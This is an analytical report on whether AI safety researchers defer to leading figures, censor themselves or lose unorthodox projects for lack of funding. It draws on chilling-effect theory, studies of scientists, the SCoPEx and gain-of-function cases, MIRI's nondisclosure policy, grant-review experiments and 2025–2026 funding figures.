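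Effective altruist organisations could point to their efforts to invite criticism. MIT Technology Review reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for critiques in June 2022, and that another funder offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. Individual readers were often sympathetic to critics too. In a forum thread on Cremer's essay, Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, one reader found "some very legitimate concerns" in it, along with a few cheap shots, and hoped she would keep engaging with the movement.

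In a separate forum debate, other critics replied that well-known insiders are badly placed to judge whether the movement welcomes criticism, because their own criticism gets a kinder reception. That seems right, and it limits what the contests can show. An organisation may reward criticism of its methods and still make life hard for people who question its basic aims.

### Disagreement in public

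AI safety researchers also often argue with each other in public. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and Christiano replied the same month with a list of where he agreed and disagreed. Both men are among the thinkers whom others supposedly follow.

Participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* were divided too. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story that a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. Three opposed a pause in AI development and one supported it. *Big Picture AI Safety* concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might infer.

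They also disagreed about interpretability. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception by an AI system. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more of the effort to go into testing models from the outside. Two years later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. A leading laboratory's public retreat from a popular method is evidence against the idea that the whole field is stuck in one way of thinking.

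Disagreement among leading researchers does not show how much everyone else defers, though. If 500 people divide into five camps and each camp repeats its leader's view, the field will look diverse but have only five independent opinions. The interviews were mostly with senior people, who are the most likely to have opinions of their own.

Still, nearly everyone in these debates thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe, partly because people who don't think so rarely join the field. That belief may be right, but debates among people who share it are a poor test of it.

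### When deferring is reasonable

If a newcomer spends a weekend on a question that her colleagues have studied for ten years and reaches a different answer, she has probably made a mistake. Gregory Lewis made the general argument in a 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He thought that people should usually give little weight to the view they personally find most persuasive, and adopt something close to an idealised consensus of experts. An opinion is not more likely to be true because it is mine, and if someone equally well informed disagrees with me, either of us could be wrong.

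This is good advice for a person who wants accurate beliefs, but it can make the group less accurate. For example, 100 newcomers and one experienced forecaster might each estimate when some AI milestone will arrive. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 years for each newcomer and 5 years for the forecaster. A newcomer would be most accurate if she gave 80% of the weight to the forecaster's estimate and 20% to her own.

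| What each newcomer reports | Typical error of one report | Typical error of the average of 100 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own estimate | 10 years | 1 year |
| The forecaster's estimate | 5 years | 5 years |
| The best mixture of the two | 4.5 years | 4 years |

Deferring cuts each newcomer's error by more than half, but the average of the reports is four times less accurate than if the newcomers had reported their own estimates.

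The case for independence depends on the newcomers making different mistakes. If they have all taken the same introductory course, they may share part of their error. Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 6 years, with each person's total error unchanged. The average of their estimates would then be off by about 6 years, and the group would do better to repeat the forecaster's estimate. So newcomers may be right to defer, especially when they have all learned the subject from the same place.

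Lewis's advice is harder to follow when nobody knows who the experts are. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but nobody can yet check most predictions about advanced AI. The people who have studied the question longest also disagree. A newcomer therefore has to use her own judgment to choose whom to trust, and if she picks the most famous person, she will add to the problem that worried Turner.

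She may also need to practise working out answers herself. Someone who always looks up the experts' answer first will find this hard to learn, and the field will need new experts in ten years.

### Reporting independent impressions

A researcher who follows Lewis's advice can still report her independent impression alongside her adjusted belief. She might say, "My own estimate is 2045. After hearing what other people think, I'd say 2035." She can then plan her work around 2035. Lewis similarly recommended distinguishing how things look in one's own judgment from what one believes all things considered.

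*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests ways to say where a forecast comes from. In one example, the speaker put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's reflection and got a median of 2030, but had not checked all its assumptions. In another, the speaker admits to deferring to Cotra because she seems to have thought about timelines most. In a third, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. A listener who hears only "2030" from the first two speakers might count two independent forecasts, although both depend on Cotra's work.

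The same post points out that a group may sensibly adopt one timeline as a working assumption, since the field needs people preparing for different possibilities. A team can plan for AI arriving in 2030 without every member believing it will. This becomes a problem when outsiders mistake the team's plan for several independent forecasts.

Asking a researcher for two figures has weaknesses. Once she has heard her colleagues' estimates, she may not be able to reconstruct what she would have thought without them, so it is better to write a figure down before the discussion. She may also try to look independent by raising the doubts everyone expects while keeping quiet about what confuses her. And if she fears that an unpopular estimate will harm her career, she will adjust both figures.

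## Do researchers abandon worthwhile work because others might object?

A researcher who fears her colleagues' reaction may change her next project as well as the figures she reports to them. She may give up the project she wanted to do without anyone forbidding it, and if she never mentioned it, nobody will know.

### How fear stops permitted work

The theory of chilling effects comes from American free speech law. In 1964 the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true statements if they doubted they could prove them in court or afford the case (Penney 2022, *Understanding Chilling Effects*).

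Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) developed this into a general theory. A speaker may know that her words are lawful and still fear that a court will decide otherwise, and she has to pay for a defence even if she wins. Schauer thought that silencing lawful speech was a worse error than leaving unlawful speech unpunished, so the law should try harder to avoid it, even if that means more unlawful speech goes unpunished.

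A researcher choosing a project faces a similar risk. She would personally gain *b* from the project, but there is a chance *q* that colleagues will decide she has crossed a line, in which case she loses *c*. She goes ahead only if *b* is greater than *qc*. If she would lose ten times as much from a dispute as she would gain from the project, a 10% chance of one is enough to stop her. This is true even if the project would be worth far more to the world, because most of that benefit would go to other people while she took all of the blame.

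She will also avoid more of the permitted work when she is less sure where the line is. In a simple model, proposals are spread evenly on a scale of riskiness from 0 to 100, and her colleagues object only to those above 50. Her estimate of the line has a normally distributed error, and she pursues a proposal only if its chance of crossing the line is small enough.

| Her situation | Riskiest project she will try | Permitted projects she avoids |
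| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear rule (standard deviation of 2 points) | 47 | 5% |
| Vague norm (standard deviation of 15 points) | 31 | 38% |
| Vague norm, and a dispute costs her twice as much | 25 | 49% |

Informal norms are usually vague. A researcher can ask a biosafety committee what it forbids, and if it turns her down, she can ask for its reasons and revise the plan. But disapproving colleagues may never make a decision she could challenge. They might stop inviting her to workshops or tell a funder she is reckless. A researcher who drops a project to avoid an argument will never learn whether anyone would have objected.

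Penney doubts that people weigh costs and benefits in this way. He cites psychological research in which they often failed to, and points out that many people do not know what the law forbids. In his view, a chilling effect is a form of conformity. People who are unsure how to behave look for a social norm and follow it, so they say what others seem to expect and keep quiet about the rest. The legal scholar Suneal Bedi complains that lawyers treat the chilling effect as self-evident although hardly anyone has tested it.

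If Schauer's theory is right, clearer rules and milder penalties should bring the abandoned projects back. If Penney's is right, researchers may keep avoiding a topic even after the penalty is gone, because they still see nobody respectable working on it. The gap might not even be visible, since people in the field would be busy with acceptable projects.

### Asking scientists what they did not do

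An idea that a researcher drops before writing anything down is harder to trace than a rejected proposal or a suppressed paper, because it leaves no record and the researcher may soon forget it. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005), in *Science*, ran into this problem when they planned a survey of "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge that scientists consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. In ten pilot interviews, few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research.

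They therefore switched to longer interviews, with 41 researchers at leading American departments in fields such as neuroscience, microbiology, sociology and addiction research. The interviewer first asked about a well-known controversy in the person's field, then whether they or a colleague had ever avoided a topic because it might be controversial.

Nearly half of the researchers felt constrained by formal rules, but as a group they felt more affected by informal ones. Some had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights activists, and one wanted to "lunatic-proof my life as much as possible". Others learned that a subject was off limits only after they had published on it. Forty-two percent said someone had targeted their work for censure.

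In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) went back to the same interviews and found that researchers mentioned the expectation of punishment more often than any other constraint. They had learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues, and one such story can deter dozens of people who have never been threatened themselves. An addiction researcher described someone who had studied controlled drinking as a treatment for alcoholics. The state withdrew his funding, and he left the field.

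About 90% of these researchers disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clashed with society's norms. They enjoyed controversy among scientists but dreaded a fight with politicians or the public, which is a reason to doubt that an ordinary objection from a colleague has the same effect. The difference may be less clear in a small field, where the colleague who objects may also advise the main funder.

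The interviews show how researchers come to avoid topics, but not how often they do. Kempner and her co-authors deliberately chose controversial fields, and fewer than half of the 95 people they approached took part. The participants had all succeeded at top universities, so the sample excluded anyone whom a controversy had driven out of academia.

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review, cites a national survey in which 34% of US faculty said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. That figure includes people who ignored the pressure. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* examined ten contentious conclusions, on subjects such as sex differences and discrimination, and found that more conservative professors censored themselves more on all ten. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.35, but are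 what one would expect if people with minority opinions have more to fear. Nobody has shown that the figures from these surveys carry over to technical work on AI.

### The NIH researchers on a list

A mistake in Washington let Kempner study a threat to research funding that nobody carried out. In July 2003 Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. In October, a congressional staff member sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later claimed to have written the list. NIH reviewed the grants, judged all of them scientifically sound and cancelled none.

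Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers involved two to three years later, then sent a survey to all 162. Of these, 82 replied. They reported making these changes because of the controversy:

| Change | Share of the 82 |
| --- | --- |
| Removed potentially controversial words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
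| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Moved to a more secure job, left the country or left academic research | 5% |

Much of the rewording was cosmetic. One researcher explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." The 17% who gave up studies, about 14 people, are better evidence of lost research. Even if none of the 80 who did not reply had dropped anything, about 9% of the targeted researchers would have given up at least one study because of the controversy.

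Some researchers reacted with defiance. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several said being listed had made them more determined to finish their work, though they too censored themselves in some way.

Kempner says her study cannot prove that the controversy caused the changes. Researchers often drop projects, and she had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. Those who replied were remembering events from years before. People with a grievance may have been more willing to take part, but three scientists declined because they feared that somebody might subpoena the data. Because of the rewording, a search of the grant database for words like "homosexual" would find fewer projects even if the research had continued unchanged, so it would not be a reliable check.

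Other researchers noticed less of an effect. In ABC News' *'Chilling Effect'*, an NIH official said the agency had not changed its peer review, and a research director at the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, said his organisation had not felt constrained.

The case shows that researchers may abandon work after a threat that is never carried out. But the threat came from politicians who could cut the researchers' funding, which is more frightening than a worried email from a colleague.

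### Harvard's stratospheric experiment

A field's losses are easier to see when the researchers had announced their plans. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a project by Frank Keutsch and David Keith at Harvard to learn how fine particles behave in the stratosphere. This would help people judge solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. A balloon would release at most a couple of kilograms of material and then fly back through the plume to measure it. According to *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?* (2024), an article by members of the project's advisory committee, it would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind.

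Harvard set up the committee in 2019 to advise whether the project should proceed and on what conditions. The team then planned a June 2021 flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, that would only test the equipment and release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking the authorities to stop the flight. They argued that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that nobody had consulted the Saami.

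In March 2021 the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had engaged with the public in Sweden, including Indigenous people. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called the flight off. The committee had asked only for a delay, but the balloon never flew. According to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), the researchers told it in late 2023 that they intended to suspend the project. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing it.

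ETC Group (2024), a campaigning organisation that had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, called the project's end "a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples organizations". Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, also blames opposition for the failure to conduct any field tests. But a UC Santa Cruz statement about the advisory committee's co-chair says that the project ended "for a variety of reasons". Keith had left for the University of Chicago in 2023, and Keutsch said he wanted to turn to other research. *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, published on Legal Planet, says that oversight had been a struggle partly because it began several years after the project did. Opposition clearly helped to stop the Swedish flight, but it is less clear how much it influenced the decision to end the project more than two years later.

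Making the experiment smaller would not have satisfied its opponents. They were less worried about two kilograms of dust than about where the research would lead, and even a flight that released nothing was a step in that direction. Some were also defending a community's right to be consulted, which better data would not settle. Shuchi Talati, who sat on the committee, agrees that such research needs oversight and public engagement, but in DSG's *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* she warns against limiting worthwhile research prematurely.

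In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without consulting the public. The Mexican government then said it would ban such experiments. By that time the Harvard team, which had asked for advice, had been through years of review, and objections had kept it from releasing anything.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

A scientist in the 2005 study said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen", but some microbiologists disagreed. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and in a few cases it makes a virus more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might begin. The H5N1 influenza experiments of 2011 had already divided scientists. Then, in the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

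That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause at first affected 21 NIH projects. An agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let ten of the projects continue. These included efforts to adapt the MERS virus to mice, because ordinary mice do not catch MERS and scientists therefore cannot test treatments on them. The other eleven, eight on influenza and three on MERS, remained on hold.

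During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. Its biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing experiments that might create a potential pandemic pathogen.

Whether the pause was wise depends on how dangerous the eleven projects were, which experts still dispute. If they could have started a pandemic, stopping them was not a chilling effect, since that term covers only worthwhile work. The MERS mouse studies are a better example of the harm a broad rule can do, but because the rule was formal, people could see that it had stopped the wrong projects, and NIH could let them resume. Kempner, Perlis and Merz had argued that formal constraints bias science, but that people can see the bias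 and campaign to change it, whereas informal constraints leave "few markers".

The official count covers projects that already had funding or were seeking it, but not those of researchers who saw the announcement and never applied. Even with the exemptions, a student choosing a thesis topic in 2015 had good reason to avoid influenza transmission.

The rules became stricter again in the 2020s. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy on risky pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until there was a new policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five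 years. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

Researchers had to decide whether their work was "dangerous" before the detailed policy existed, and a wrong guess could hurt everyone at their university. This combination is close to the one Schauer described. A cautious administrator might well give up projects that the government never meant to stop.

### MIRI's private research

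In the best-documented case of AI safety researchers holding back, the researchers set the rule themselves. In November 2018 MIRI, the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a specific safety benefit.

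Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in *2018 update*. MIRI was trying to understand basic concepts such as optimisation well enough to build AI systems that people could aim reliably. He could not predict whether the results would also help others build more powerful systems. Some might be like interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that makes calculations safer but no faster, while others might be like probability theory, which eventually led to modern machine learning.

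This uncertainty had affected what MIRI's researchers allowed themselves to think. Soares reported that many of them, himself included, would "flinch away" from an idea if they had not yet worked out whether it could advance AI capabilities. He thought the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the important ones. For example, if 5 of 100 ideas are dangerous but a researcher can quickly confirm the safety of only 40, she will avoid 55 harmless ideas along with the 5 dangerous ones.

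Soares therefore presented secrecy as a remedy for self-censorship. If a conversation would stay private, people could follow an idea first and worry about publication later. He said that researchers at closed retreats reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Their reports are useful because people seldom notice this kind of inhibition in themselves. But the reports came from colleagues who favoured secrecy, and nobody compared the work they produced with and without it.

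He also listed the drawbacks MIRI expected, which he thought would be "substantial". It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders and raise money. MIRI could do less to speed up other people's work, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

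The data are hard to interpret. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that recruitment was going well, with six to eight hires likely by the end of 2019, but the policy was then only a few months old. In late 2020 Soares announced that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed, and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Secrecy may have contributed by keeping out critics who could have found flaws sooner, or the research problems may have been too hard. Outsiders cannot tell, because they have not seen most of the work.

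Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, wrote in 2021 that researchers there had been told not to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that somebody had a secret project. She was describing the period before the public announcement, and other people who knew MIRI disputed parts of her account. If she was right about this, the secrecy also kept researchers from discussing their work with the colleagues they were supposed to be able to talk to freely.

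In early 2024, MIRI shifted its priority from technical research to policy work and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to a general audience in a 2025 book. An organisation trying to persuade governments has much less reason to keep its arguments private.

There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 of other safety researchers withholding finished work for fear of advancing capabilities. Some researchers still advise withholding certain results, as Barez and colleagues did in 2026, but a researcher who follows that advice has no reason to announce it. The shortage of examples could therefore mean either that the practice is rare or that researchers keep it quiet.

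### Other reasons for silence

Companies also keep research private to protect their products, and from outside this can look the same as restraint for safety reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's design and training, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Without seeing OpenAI's internal discussions, outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, so secrecy at large AI companies is poor evidence about deference among researchers.

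Legal threats are a separate concern. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid some of the tests that outside researchers would need to run to find dangerous behaviour, and a company can close the account of anyone who runs them. In March 2024 researchers published an open letter, signed by hundreds of people, asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety testing. The signatories feared that the risk of losing access or being sued would deter researchers from running such tests.

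This is a chilling effect in Schauer's original sense. A company can remedy it fairly directly by specifying in its terms which tests it allows, but it is much harder to write down what would make a colleague angry.

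## Do unorthodox research agendas go unfunded because of deference?

Even a researcher who isn't worried about her colleagues' reactions needs funding. Funding is harder to get for an unorthodox agenda, meaning a research programme that most established researchers or funders in a field regard as unpromising or harmful, because those people often review the proposals. But they may be right. Most unusual ideas fail, so if nobody will fund an agenda, that is some evidence that it is weak.

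A field can still lose most of its good unorthodox ideas this way. Suppose reviewers see 100 unorthodox proposals, of which 10 would succeed, and they reject 95% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. They reject six of the ten good proposals, but only about 7% of all the proposals they reject are good. Anyone who calls a particular rejected agenda a missed opportunity will therefore usually be wrong. Single examples prove little, so experiments on grant review are a better place to start.

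### How reviewers score novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment conducted within a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease, and 142 of the school's faculty members each scored about 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it. The top 12 proposals won $2,500 each and a better chance in a later round worth $1 million.

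A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal. Boudreau and colleagues then measured the proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers.

A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. After adjusting for the reviewer, the topic and the author's publication record, a linear estimate puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The estimate uses only the 689 of 2,130 reviews that covered proposals from inside the university, because the others lacked the necessary information about authors.

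These reviewers worked alone and never saw each other's scores, so they could not have been deferring to each other. A field can evidently penalise novel work even when every reviewer judges independently, and adding reviewers would not help if they all share that tendency. Boudreau and colleagues think experts misread ideas outside the framework they know. But they did not observe how good the proposals were, and they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

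They also found that the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about a point lower than those furthest from it, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. The lowest score on a panel may therefore come from the reviewer who knows the most about the subject.

### When reviewers see each other's scores

Many funders let reviewers compare opinions before settling on a score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this in two more competitions run by a US medical school, with 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and over $250,000 in awards. Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own. The experimenters had invented these scores, so whether they were harsh or generous did not depend on what anyone else thought of the proposal.

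Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own lowered their score by an average of 0.76 points relative to reviewers who saw similar scores, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. One competition used an eight-point scale and the other a nine-point scale. Reviewers in a small control group, who saw only their own score again, did not change their scores.

The gap between 0.76 and 0.45 may exaggerate how much more criticism sways reviewers than praise does. Reviewers who gave very high scores could only be shown lower ones, and those who gave very low scores could only be shown higher ones, so the two groups differ. Among the 430 reviews with middling scores, where reviewers could have been shown either, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing reviewers who began with the same score gives 0.66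 and 0.50, and comparing each reviewer's own decisions across proposals gives 0.91 and 0.51. The experiments show clearly that reviewers move towards other people's scores, but give weaker evidence that they move further towards low ones.

In the second competition, reviewers also had to explain their decisions. When they had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments were about the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% when the scores were higher and 62% when they were similar. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw scores of 1–3, lowered the score to 3, and wrote that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a confounding factor. The flaw may well have been real, but the reviewer mentioned it only after seeing the invented scores. Most proposals have some flaw that a reviewer will find if prompted to look.

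Giving a low score extra weight can be sensible. If specialists are harsher, as Boudreau and colleagues found, a low score is a sign that the reviewer knows the subject. Reviewers in both of Lane's competitions were also anonymous to each other, so they had little reason to fear disagreeing with a colleague. In a committee whose members know each other, that fear could add to the effect.

Lane and colleagues looked separately at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Reviewers lowered their own scores in 25% of these reviews and raised them in 9%. Re-ranking the proposals on the revised scores replaced four of the top ten in one competition and two of the top five in the other, enough to affect who won. Nobody measured how risky the displaced proposals were or followed what became of them, so the study doesn't show whether the changes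 removed bold ideas or bad ones.

### How an average gives one reviewer a veto

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, say that science agencies typically decide by a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. Boudreau's reviewers did not disagree more about novel proposals than about familiar ones, so this may vary between fields. When a funder can pay for only a few proposals, averaging can work much like a veto, even though it counts supporters' scores as well as critics'.

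Suppose *n* reviewers score a proposal, the funder requires an average of at least *L*, and all the reviewers but one give an average of *m*. The proposal succeeds only if the remaining reviewer gives it at least

*nL* − (*n* − 1)*m*.

With five reviewers and a scale from 1 to 9, the lowest score that the fifth reviewer can give without sinking the proposal is:

| Average needed for funding | If the other four give 8 | If the other four give 9 |
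| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |

If the funder can afford every proposal that averages 6, four keen reviewers can make up for any low score from a fifth. If competition raises the required average to 8, they have little room to do so because their scores are already near the top of the scale. A proposal that all five rate 8 then gets the money, while one that four consider outstanding and rate 9, but the fifth rates 3, averages 7.8 and fails.

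Letting reviewers see the scores can make this worse. Four 9s and a 4 average 8, so the proposal just succeeds. If each supporter then lowered their score by 0.76 and the critic raised theirs by 0.45, the average would fall to 7.5. The real drop might be smaller, because Lane's reviewers saw what looked like several people agreeing, which is more persuasive than a lone critic.

The critic may still be right. If the 4 came from the only specialist on the panel, her score may have kept the funder from backing a flawed proposal. A champion rule, under which one strong supporter is enough, would rescue the contested proposal but would also fund some that should be rejected. Averaging makes no distinction between a specialist's fatal objection and a generalist's lack of interest when both produce the same score.

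### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Grant experiments cannot show what the rejected work would have achieved. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) gets closer by examining what outsiders do after an eminent life scientist dies prematurely. An earlier version of the paper covers 452 such scientists. Early deaths help here because their timing has little to do with how promising a field is.

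After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. Many of these outsiders were new to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues describe intellectual, social and resource barriers that keep outsiders away, and conclude that star scientists "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long".

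This is better evidence of lost work than a list of rejected proposals, because the outsiders did the research and others found it useful, which makes it hard to dismiss as weak. But the evidence doesn't separate deference from other causes. Some outsiders may have expected a hostile reception, while others may have thought that the star's laboratory would get results first or take most of the available money. Citations also measure attention rather than truth. And an average rise of 8.6% suggests that the stars were delaying some outside work rather than keeping most of it out.

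### Who pays for AI safety research

In AI safety, a few organisations supply most of the philanthropic money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November 2026, gives these estimates for the largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
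| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |

With the bulletin's smaller funders included in the total, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of funding in 2025 and should provide about 54% in 2026. By a standard measure, funding in 2025 was as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equal-sized funders, and in 2026 it should be as concentrated as if it came from about three. These figures are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, the $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, and the bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

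Separate funders may also share donors. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, supplied the rest and also donates to Lightcone Commons. This overlap matters less because SFF and Lightcone Commons use their own evaluators, so a donor to both can still get two opinions.

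A researcher whom the funders don't know may first struggle to get anyone to read a proposal. By Manifund's account, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety funding. The funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. The share open to researchers they don't know is higher, because Coefficient Giving also has open calls for particular kinds of work, such as founding new AI safety organisations. But a funder that looks for grantees through people it already trusts can miss an unorthodox agenda without anyone deciding against it.

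### Which agendas receive the money?

The public totals cover broad categories, so it is hard to see how individual research ideas fare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of the roughly $34 million SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field. Neither figure shows how much went to interpretability, for example, or to mathematical theories of agency.

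Individual grants vary widely in size. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for one organisation, Resolution, about two and a half times everything SFF recommended in its main round. The first round of a fund for research on corrigibility, which means designing AI systems that accept correction from people, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Other funders may support corrigibility, and most of the applications may have been poor, so this comparison alone does not show that the subject is underfunded.

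In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and found that few thought existing research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. This is a reason to try more approaches, but it does not support any particular one, since researchers who agree that the current portfolio is inadequate may each have a different neglected idea in mind. AE Studio also had an interest in the answer, because it describes its own work as pursuing "neglected approaches".

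The evidence that objections affect grants is more direct at SFF. During the 2026 round, the company that runs SFF's process asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose effects were disputed. Each could answer positively, negatively or not at all. According to Manifund, the company now says that the panel's advice is not binding and that earlier messages wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants. Its chief executive also acknowledged that some applications the company's evaluators had recommended did not go forward, and that the process caused "confusion and uncertainty".

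This does not show that the panel stopped any of those grants, because the company had other objections, such as not wanting to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI. But even non-binding advice can become an informal veto, and applicants who believed the panel had a formal veto had reason to plan around it.

### Would more large funders protect unorthodox work?

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, thinks the field needs more than one dominant funder. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), he argues that a single programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and that even an excellent officer has blind spots. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" An organisation may then drop an idea that Coefficient Giving would have liked, because nobody wants to find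 out how it would react. With a second funder of similar size, the organisation could take the idea there.

Supporters of centralised funding reply that large grantmakers have more expertise, avoid paying for the same thing twice, and can share sensitive information about applicants more easily. They also cite the unilateralist's curse, since with several funders, a harmful project gets funded if any one of them misjudges it. Lewars calls this objection "real and serious", but thinks a handful of professional funders would be fairly safe. He expects fewer than fifteen comparable funders.

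The model that Bostrom and colleagues used for the curse can test this. If funders make the same kind of errors as the five researchers deciding whether to publish, and each acts on its own estimate, the chances of funding are:

| Independent funders | Good project (worth +1) | Harmful project (worth −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 97% | 29% |
| 5 | over 99% | 58% |
| 15 | over 99% | 93% |

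A second funder raises the chance of funding a good project and the chance of funding a harmful one by the same 13 percentage points. If good and harmful projects are equally common and matter equally, these effects cancel out. Under the same assumptions, fifteen funders are far too many, because each one after the second makes things worse. Most good projects already have money by then, while the harmful ones get another chance with every new funder.

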